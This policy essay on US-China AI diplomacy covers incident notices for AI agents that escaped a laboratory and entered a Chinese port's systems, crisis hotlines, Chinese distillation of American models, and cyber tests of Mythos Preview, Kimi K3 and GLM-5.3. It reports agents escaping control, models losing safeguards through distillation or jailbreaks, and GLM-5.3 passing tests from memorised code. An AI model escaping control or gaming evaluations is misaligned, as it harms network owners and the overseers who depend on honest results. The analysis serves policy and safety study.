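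A first notice could be much shorter, with only the time of the escape, the internet addresses the agents used, signs that would help an engineer recognise them, a statement that no government agency had ordered the attack, and a contact. That is enough to clean the port's servers, and the US would not have to disclose the root cause. The statement about government agencies would be hard to trust, because a government whose spies had just been caught would say the same thing.

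The laboratory could supply some proof without giving away its methods. If it stated in the notice that it would shut the agents down at 14:00, and the intruders in Ningbo disappeared at that time, the Chinese engineers would know that the sender controlled them. But they would not know that the intrusion was an accident unless they saw the laboratory's records or had a history of earlier notices that turned out to be true.

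How Beijing should respond is even less settled. The September texts do not require it to acknowledge the message, say what the agents took, keep the matter private or hold off retaliation while its experts check. It might ask for the laboratory's logs or compensation. It could also publish the notice as evidence that Washington cannot control its own companies, and an American official who expected this would be slower to send the next one.

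### Late and false notices

By Wednesday the port has been running again for three days. The notice can still help other companies whose systems the agents entered undetected. But Beijing may already have publicly blamed the US military, in which case it would have to withdraw the accusation or call the notice a lie. If Beijing had retaliated with its own intrusion, American officials would be apologising while the US was under attack.

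A false notice could do harm even if the sender believed it. If the laboratory gave the wrong addresses, Chinese engineers might shut down healthy systems and leave the infected ones running. A government could also lie, passing off a spying operation as a runaway agent. One exposed lie would discredit later warnings, including true ones.

The sooner a government reports an attack, the less accurate its notice is likely to be. In the Hugging Face case, a notice sent on 16 July would have had to leave the source blank. The sensible compromise is to send an early notice marked as provisional and correct it later, as the European code allows through updates. Both governments would have to agree beforehand not to treat a correction as an admission of bad faith, and practise with trivial cases. Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies partly for this reason.

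### The 2015 cyber agreement

Presidents Obama and Xi agreed in September 2015 that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. The deal did not cover ordinary espionage. They also promised to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and set up a ministerial dialogue with a hotline for problems with those requests.

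The agreement can explain only part of the initial decline in break-ins by groups based in China. FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that these break-ins had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time, and the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for hacking in May 2014.

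It did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was well outside the terms of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and government agencies, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the charge.

American officials had to judge compliance with the 2015 agreement from the break-ins that they or private companies happened to detect, and from who seemed to be responsible. A rule against AI-directed state attacks would be just as hard to check, and might be harder, because attackers who use downloaded models leave less evidence of who they are. This supports Elmgren and Koh's decision to leave state attacks out of the channel, but it gives little reason to exclude notices of accidents. Each side could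 benefit from secretly breaking its 2015 promise, whereas a government gains much less by hiding an accident whose victim already knows that something is wrong.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

The record of US-China crisis lines is poor. Elmgren and Koh recount that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and again in 2001, when an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan. China also left a second line, the Defense Telephone Link, unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. Setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice.

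Chinese leaders seem to have treated answering as a favour they could withhold to show displeasure, and a serious AI incident would probably cause displeasure too. But in all these crises Washington wanted a conversation, whereas an incident notice is useful to the recipient even if nobody replies. A Chinese engineer can read a list of addresses while the Foreign Ministry is refusing to take calls. That is a good reason to build the channel around written messages to a technical office that is staffed at night. Elmgren and Koh also want civilian agencies to run it, because they expect military institutions to be more sensitive to political quarrels. They suggest the State Department and the Commerce Department's testing centre on the American side, and the Foreign Ministry and the internet regulator on the Chinese side.

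A political dispute would be more likely to stop a government from sending reports than from receiving them. A government that has just cancelled several meetings in protest is unlikely to voluntarily report an embarrassing accident, even if the channel works well.

In September 2026 Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposed learning from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a military forum that has done better. Officers from the two countries' navies and air forces meet under it to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Their AI version would write shared definitions, exchange routine information, set up the procedure for notices and review incidents afterwards. The review would suit Ningbo well, because by then the two sides could combine the evidence each holds.

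The maritime talks are active. The two militaries met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, and a separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But Beijing cancelled the maritime meetings too after Pelosi's visit, and they did not resume until 2024. Regular meetings can eventually resume after a quarrel, but that is not much use to somebody dealing with AI agents in a port.

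### Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that diplomatic messages were too slow. According to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington had been giving its telegrams to a messenger and hoping he went straight to the telegraph office. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

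The 1988 US-Soviet agreement on missile launches is a closer model for incident notices. It requires Washington and Moscow to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, launch area and impact area. The messages go through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that both governments staff around the clock. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices. So a narrow exchange of warnings can continue when a wider agreement is suspended, even between governments on opposite sides of a war.

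Missile launch notification works largely because launches are easy to report. Nobody has to debate whether a launch has reached a threshold, and the sender knows about it in advance. A false notice would achieve little, because American and Russian early-warning systems can detect launches. An AI laboratory, however, learns of a model's escape only afterwards, if at all, and satellites cannot detect it.

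The US and China can copy some of this. They could choose a reporting trigger that takes little judgement to apply, such as a developer losing control of agents that have reached computers abroad, and each could staff an office day and night. But both governments still lack a reliable way to learn that agents from their own country have escaped. The Pentagon knows when it is about to launch a missile, whereas the US government may first hear about escaped American agents from the Chinese company whose servers they have entered.

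## Is distillation a safety question the two sides could settle?

The evidence about distillation is split between the two countries. An American company can see requests arriving at its servers, but only the Chinese laboratory knows what it did with the answers. Washington complains that distillation is theft and also that it is dangerous, because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. Both complaints depend on what one model can learn from another's answers.

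### How a student model learns from a teacher

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, described the classic method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A large "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and a smaller "student" learns to assign the same probabilities. Given a photograph of a cat, the teacher might put 90 percent on "cat", 9 percent on "lynx" and almost nothing on "lorry". The student also learns from these probabilities that cats look rather like lynxes, which it could not learn from the label "cat" alone.

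The teacher computes a raw score z for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is called the temperature. Raising it flattens the probabilities, so that unlikely answers such as "lynx" have more influence on the student. The student then adjusts itself to make this loss as small as possible:

L = α T² H(p, q) + (1 − α) H(y, q₁)

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, q₁ is the student's probabilities at the ordinary temperature of 1, and y is the correct answer. H is the cross-entropy, H(a, b) = −Σ aᵢ log bᵢ, which is smallest when b matches a. The weight α sets how much the student learns from the teacher rather than from the correct answers, and the factor T² keeps the teacher's influence from fading as the temperature rises.

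Hinton and his colleagues tested this by removing every 3 from the handwritten digits used to train the student. After they corrected one setting, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

A customer of a paid AI service usually gets only text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one from many thousands of possibilities. The customer sees the chosen token and none of the probabilities behind it. Training on that text uses a simpler loss:

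L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here, x is the question and yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer. The student learns to make each of the teacher's tokens more likely, given the question and the answer so far. This is how developers train language models on any text, so a laboratory needs no special access to do it.

A token of text carries much less information than a full set of probabilities, so it is important to get the teacher's reasoning as well as its answer. Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A laboratory can also ask the teacher to mark the student's attempts and train the student to get higher marks, which is a form of reinforcement learning.

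### What carries over and what does not

Distillation transfers mathematical skill well. In the *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), researchers trained a much smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from DeepSeek's own R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when they trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone.

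Far fewer examples can be enough. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google model. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. But Qwen had already learned a lot of mathematics in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of text. A weak base model would have gained much less. DeepSeek's researchers cautioned that surpassing today's best models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

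Distillation can also transfer less obvious traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, but the effect generally disappeared when the two had different base models. Chinese laboratories mostly build their own base models, so they are unlikely to pick up Claude's caution this way.

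Distillation makes dangerous abilities easier to acquire. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues trained open-weight models on a protected frontier model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. The training closed about 40 percent of the gap between the open-weight models and an unprotected frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks. The protected model had never given a dangerous answer, so its safeguards had worked as designed.

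### The companies' figures

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and were collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. Google's threat intelligence group had documented similar attempts on its Gemini models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from the same month, is more specific. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly reached it through resellers who hid where the requests came from. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new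 model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Anthropic told two senators about a campaign by Alibaba. Anthropic described a bigger campaign in a September report. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives that report's figures for Alibaba and DeepSeek, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* gives the figure for Moonshot.

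| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Where Anthropic reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | February post |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Not given | February post |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | February post |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | April to June 2026 | Letter to senators |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 | September report |
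| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 | September report |
| DeepSeek | Over 12 million | 14 days in July 2026 | September report |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping months, so they shouldn't be added together. The later figure is five times larger but involves about 3,500 fraudulent accounts, compared with 25,000 for the earlier one. Anthropic may have found a separate operation or changed how it counted.

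Some of these exchanges may not have been for training. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar. A company could do that to give its customers better answers, though it could also keep the answers and train on them later.

Suppose an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. The 16 million exchanges reported in February, across all three campaigns, would then total 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek said it pre-trained its V3 model. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 302 billion tokens, or 2 percent. If the exchanges contained long reasoning and averaged 10,000 tokens, Alibaba's total would be about 10 percent of V3's.

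These amounts are small compared with a pre-training corpus but very large for the later training stage, in which a developer teaches a model to reason and use tools. Alibaba's campaign would have produced nearly 190 times as many examples as DeepSeek used in its own distillation experiment. Even the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would be useful if they were well chosen.

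### The September advisory

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI repeated the accusation on the government's behalf. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, the six have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The claim of government awareness goes further than the White House's April memo, which did not accuse Beijing of approving the campaigns, but awareness does not mean that Beijing ordered them.

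The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development and "not merely a supplement". They list the American models each company allegedly used and what it wanted from them, such as software engineering skills for Alibaba and better agents for StepFun. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. But the lists include no logs or samples that an outsider could check.

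Some of the details are also puzzling. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a group of models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions, but then the period is wrong. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use. These errors don't refute the charge, but they make it harder to accept the advisory on the agencies' authority alone.

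The evidence for the general practice is better. Three competing American companies have reported it. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* recounts that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from American models' answers. It is safe to conclude that several Chinese laboratories distil American models, but the number of exchanges rests on Anthropic's own records, and the claim about the Chinese government's awareness rests on the agencies' word.

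### The accusation over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science and technology advisor, accused the company of building it with know-how from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The security agencies later also said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's improvements came from original changes to its architecture.

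Khalid doubts the accusation because Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable only on 1 July, fifteen days before K3 came out. He quotes Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who said there was "just not even frankly time". He also quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who thinks distillation matters less each year and argues that if copying answers were enough, every laboratory would already be at the frontier.

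The timing rules out building K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but not using them to finish a model that Moonshot had already pre-trained. Anthropic attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over three months, or about 250,000 a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected almost 4 million in fifteen days, several times what DeepSeek used for its student models. However, most of the 23 million may have been with other Claude models. Some people must also have been able to use Fable before 1 July, since Anthropic "restored" access on that date.

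Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, which is consistent with the charge. To show how much Fable contributed, an investigator would need K3's training data, or a version of K3 trained without Fable's answers. Only Moonshot could provide either. Testing the finished model would reveal little about Fable's contribution, because the web contains so much text written by Claude and ChatGPT that any laboratory training on web pages learns from some of it.

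### The answers from Beijing

China's Commerce Ministry replied the day after the advisory. It called the accusation groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). In the statement, most of which appears in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry said that American companies' own research reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It accused some American developers of abusing their market position by writing broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements, and called the advisory an attempt to protect a monopoly over computing power.

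The charge of double standards is partly fair, since Washington doesn't object when American companies distil. But the licence usually allows an American company to distil a Chinese open-weight model, whereas a Chinese company that opens accounts under false names to reach Claude is breaking the seller's terms. The ministry responds that the terms are unfair, which is a reason to challenge them but hardly justifies using false names.

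Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry told reporters that China's progress in AI came from "high-level technological self-reliance" and urged Washington to avoid smears, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Her statement implies that Chinese companies don't depend on American models, while the Commerce Ministry defends learning from them as normal. Both can be true if distillation is common but not the main source of China's progress. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's questions about the advisory.

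### Do distilled models lose the original's safeguards?

Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The way distillation works supports this. If a laboratory asks Claude only about coding and mathematics, the answers will contain few refusals for the new model to learn from. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers on Anthropic's servers, and training on Claude's answers will not reproduce them.

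Distillation can also weaken safeguards the student model already had. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre reported that an R1 model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8 percent for American models. That comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from how much safety training each developer did.

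Chinese laboratories can add their own safeguards, and they know how to train a model to refuse requests. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to write "censorship-safe" answers to political questions, probably so that DeepSeek's models would learn to avoid those subjects. A laboratory that can train a model not to discuss dissidents can presumably train it not to write malware, though people who download an open-weight model can remove either restriction.

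So the missing safeguards are mainly the developer's responsibility. A Chinese laboratory that built an equally capable model without any American data, and tested it just as little, would create the same danger. Distillation makes the problem more urgent because it speeds up work on capability but not on safety. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes this better argument, warning that developers can copy capabilities without creating "proportionally robust safeguards".

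Anthropic gives the example of Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, which it says extracted cyber capabilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3. A US government centre rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so if the rating is right, these capabilities are available to many people whom neither Washington nor Beijing would want to have them.

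### A substitute for chips

The agencies say distillation reduces the compute, electricity and basic research a developer needs, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's report on V3 had said the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research.

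A laboratory that distils still needs a great many chips to pre-train a base model, and saves mostly on the later stage of training. Without a teacher, it would use its own chips to have its model attempt each problem many times, and would keep the attempts that worked. With Claude as the teacher, chips in American companies' data centres produce the worked solutions, so the laboratory is in effect renting American compute.

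The 302 billion tokens estimated for Alibaba would cost a modest sum, about $15 million at most. That figure assumes they were all output tokens from Fable, which costs $50 per million according to Exame. The other Claude models cost less.

Chip restrictions probably encourage distillation, since a company short of compute has more reason to buy reasoning from another company's model. But they are unlikely to be the main cause. Alibaba, which allegedly ran the biggest campaign, is one of China's richest technology companies and a large cloud provider. American laboratories with excellent chips routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Even if Washington lifted every chip restriction, copying a competitor's solutions would still cost less than producing new ones.

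Anthropic draws the opposite policy conclusion, arguing that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so the restrictions limit distillation as well as ordinary training. This is true of training the base model and of reinforcement learning, but less true of training on the answers, which on the estimate above would add only about 2 percent to the tokens Alibaba had to process.

Recent delays at Chinese laboratories provide a partial test. In October Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic measured this itself and called the evidence early. But people familiar with the Chinese companies have since told Reuters much the same thing, according to The Business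 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*:

- Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date, partly because of better protection against distillation.
- The protection had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.
- Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas compute.

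The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November and gives existing providers 90 days to obtain licences, so it can explain little of the delay Z.AI was already facing that month. This suggests that distillation had been saving Z.AI a significant amount of time. However, the sources are anonymous, and a company late with a model may prefer to blame American restrictions. Moonshot reportedly moved to other models, which also shows that one company can do only so much to protect itself.

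Bessent drew a more reassuring conclusion on the day of the advisory. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said in Dallas. That would be true of a laboratory that only copied, but one that learned from several American models and then added its own reinforcement learning could build a model that surpassed any one of them in some areas. Even a model slightly behind the best American one could be very good at breaking into computers.

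### A dispute over terms of use

Beijing calls distillation a commercial matter, which fairly describes most of it. A customer asks a question, pays for the answer and then uses it in a way the seller forbids. American copyright law protects works by human authors, so Claude's answers probably have no copyright of their own. No court has decided whether Moonshot or Alibaba did what Anthropic alleges.

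Distillation differs from ordinary theft in that Anthropic can point only to answers that Claude gave, whereas Google could point to files that its former engineer Linwei Ding had taken. Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of Google's AI trade secrets to a personal account, and an American jury convicted him in January 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, the State Department announced sanctions on 19 October on his Shanghai company and on a venture firm it accused of financing him, though the firm denies having invested.

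Beijing rejects American penalties in both kinds of case. On 1 December the Commerce Ministry said Washington's trade-secret sanctions had no factual basis and listed them alongside the remote-access rule, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Distinguishing distillation from theft more carefully in law would therefore make the American complaint more accurate, but it would not end the argument.

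Distillation is harder to describe as a purely commercial dispute when the copied skill is dangerous. Anthropic also says it restricted sales to China for national security reasons, so the restriction isn't an ordinary business term. A Chinese company that breaks it to make a chatbot better at customer service mainly harms Anthropic, but one that breaks it to make an open-weight model better at finding and exploiting software flaws may expose hospitals and banks in both countries to attack.

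### What an agreement could contain

A general promise not to distil would be nearly worthless. The two governments disagree about which distillation is improper, and Washington couldn't inspect Chinese training data to see whether a company had kept the promise. The 2015 cyber agreement had a similar weakness, since each side had to judge the other by the intrusions it happened to detect. Narrower promises would be easier to check:

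| Promise | Who could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories do not use false identities to reach a model whose owner refuses to sell to them | The model's owner can see suspicious accounts, and Chinese regulators could find out who was behind them | The owner would have to disclose some of how it detects them |
| Companies do not forward customers' requests to a foreign model without telling them | Regulators at home could inspect the service, and the foreign company could report requests it receives | Companies could still train on answers they obtained in other ways |
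| Developers test powerful open-weight models for cyber capabilities before release, whatever data they used | Anyone could repeat the tests on the published model | A bad result after release would come too late to recall the model |

Beijing has its own reason to want the promise about forwarding. Anthropic says that one request sent through Moonshot's Kimi service asked for analysis of closed-circuit television surveillance and was linked to the Chinese military. If that is accurate, a Chinese laboratory passed a military user's request to an American company. Chinese regulators would have good reason to stop this even if they saw nothing wrong with distillation.

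The promise on testing addresses the danger most directly and doesn't require anyone to prove where a model's abilities came from. An institute in a third country could run the same tests on American and Chinese open-weight models, which would also meet Beijing's demand for equal treatment. Testing would not make up for Anthropic's lost revenue, and Anthropic would reasonably object that its work was still helping its competitors.

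In return, Beijing would probably ask Washington to stop threatening sanctions over distillation. It might also ask about the agencies' advice that American companies quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A company can do this harmlessly, for example by leaving out reasoning or using a weaker model. But if it inserted errors, a Chinese laboratory might unknowingly train them into software that other people rely on. A promise not to insert errors deliberately would therefore benefit both countries.

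### Whether to raise it at all

Khalid warned that raising distillation could spoil the talks, and he may be right. If Bessent opened with distillation, He Lifeng could respond by bringing up chip restrictions, and the two would soon be having the argument Greer wanted to keep out of the AI talks.

The dispute over distillation has so far done little harm to the dialogue. The security agencies published their advisory twelve days before the first session in New York. China's Commerce Ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but in the same statement it said China was ready for constructive discussions through the AI Dialogue. The session took place on schedule. Afterwards, Bessent did not name distillation among the leading dangers, which may be one reason the two sides could agree on the rest.

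Washington also needs Beijing's help less than it did in September. If Anthropic's figures are right, its safeguards have achieved more in a few months than a diplomatic promise probably would have, and OpenAI, Google and Meta can build similar ones. These companies can close an account without first proving to a Chinese official who is behind it.

The complaint about lost revenue and false accounts fits better in the trade negotiations, where Bessent and He Lifeng already deal with commercial disputes and can exchange concessions. In the AI Dialogue, American officials could ask how Chinese developers test open-weight models with strong cyber capabilities before releasing them. The Americans would have to answer the same question about their own country's models, for which government testing remains voluntary.

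## Do chip restrictions delay a Chinese model with strong cyber capabilities?

American officials have two reasons to fear a Chinese Mythos-level model. China's state hackers could use it without an American company monitoring their requests, whereas Anthropic was able to monitor GTG-1002's. Chinese laboratories also release almost all their models as open weights, so the developer might publish this one too, and criminals anywhere could then run it. Washington can't forbid a Chinese company to build such a model, but it can limit the chips available to train it. How much this helps depends on how far behind Chinese laboratories are and how much of that gap is due to a shortage of chips.

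### The British tests of Mythos Preview

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. AISI's experts had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines and a deliberate path for an attacker to find. A model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt to complete the 32 steps needed to take it over. AISI thinks this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

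According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the test didn't show what it could do with the industrial ones.

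AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could partly be luck, but the older version had never completed Cooling Tower. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so Mythos Preview was no longer the only model that could finish it, though it was still the strongest in these tests.

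AISI's test networks had no security team looking for intruders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alerts. The tests also began with the model already inside the network, whereas a real attacker has to get in first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. For example, a bank with a good security team might disconnect the intruder at the fifth step, while a small hospital might not notice until the thirty-second.

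The tests may also understate the danger. The model's results were still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who paid for more tokens would probably have done better.

### The distance in months

AISI estimates how far a model is behind the frontier by finding an earlier frontier model that did about equally well and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it published estimates for two Chinese open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

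Z.AI released the better one, GLM-5.2, in June. It matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short exercises that tested particular hacking skills, but on simulated networks it matched only Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short exercises and did worse on The Last Ones than a mid-range Claude model released seven months before it. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

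Other estimates are similar. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index of general ability. The lag is longer on Epoch AI's separate cyber index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

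If Chinese laboratories took 4 to 7 months to match Mythos Preview, they would do so between August and November 2026. AISI warned against relying on this kind of projection. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps in capability, and AISI said its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

The method also counts only publicly known models. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it, and a Chinese company could have a stronger model that it hasn't released.

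### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, was too early and too weak to count as a Mythos-level model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model did clearly better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the best American models. Testers ran it on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software Google's Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. Kimi K3 made progress on many of the flaws but never fully passed an ExploitBench task, which requires turning the flaw into an attack that lets an intruder run any program on the victim's machine.

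GLM-5.3 is a more serious candidate. On 14 August, Z.AI announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company presented the model as an alternative to Mythos and argued, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters, that small security teams and developers of open-source software should also have advanced tools for cyber defence. These claims come from the company selling the model, which chooses which benchmarks to publish and may benefit from making the model sound dangerous because that also makes it sound impressive.

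Several outsiders then tested GLM-5.3. Anthropic's researchers compared it with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multistage attacks, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives some of the details. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* adds CAISI's estimate and a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives Anthropic's exact counts.

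| Chinese model | Tester | Its result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Step 17 of 32 on The Last Ones on average, with 1 of 10 attempts completed | Step 28.5 on average for the leading models |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Full exploits for none of 41 flaws | 20 of 41 on average for the leading models |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview |
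| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | 3 of 13 attacks completed at least once | 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra, on a different set of attacks |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | The most cyber-capable open-weight model so far | About four months behind the leading US systems |

The gap between 50 and 56 successes in 410 attempts is small enough to be due to chance. On this one skill, GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview about four months after Anthropic announced it. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and supports chip restrictions, so it has a motive to make the Chinese model sound alarming. But it also has a commercial reason not to tell customers that a cheaper rival matches its product. Japan's AI Safety Institute independently found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

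GLM-5.3's test results may partly reflect memorization. Irregular asked the model to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source software. In about 80 percent of the successful runs, the model used the original code from memory. Comparing the altered program with a memorized version is much easier than finding a flaw nobody has seen. Irregular had found the same behavior in closed models, so this doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

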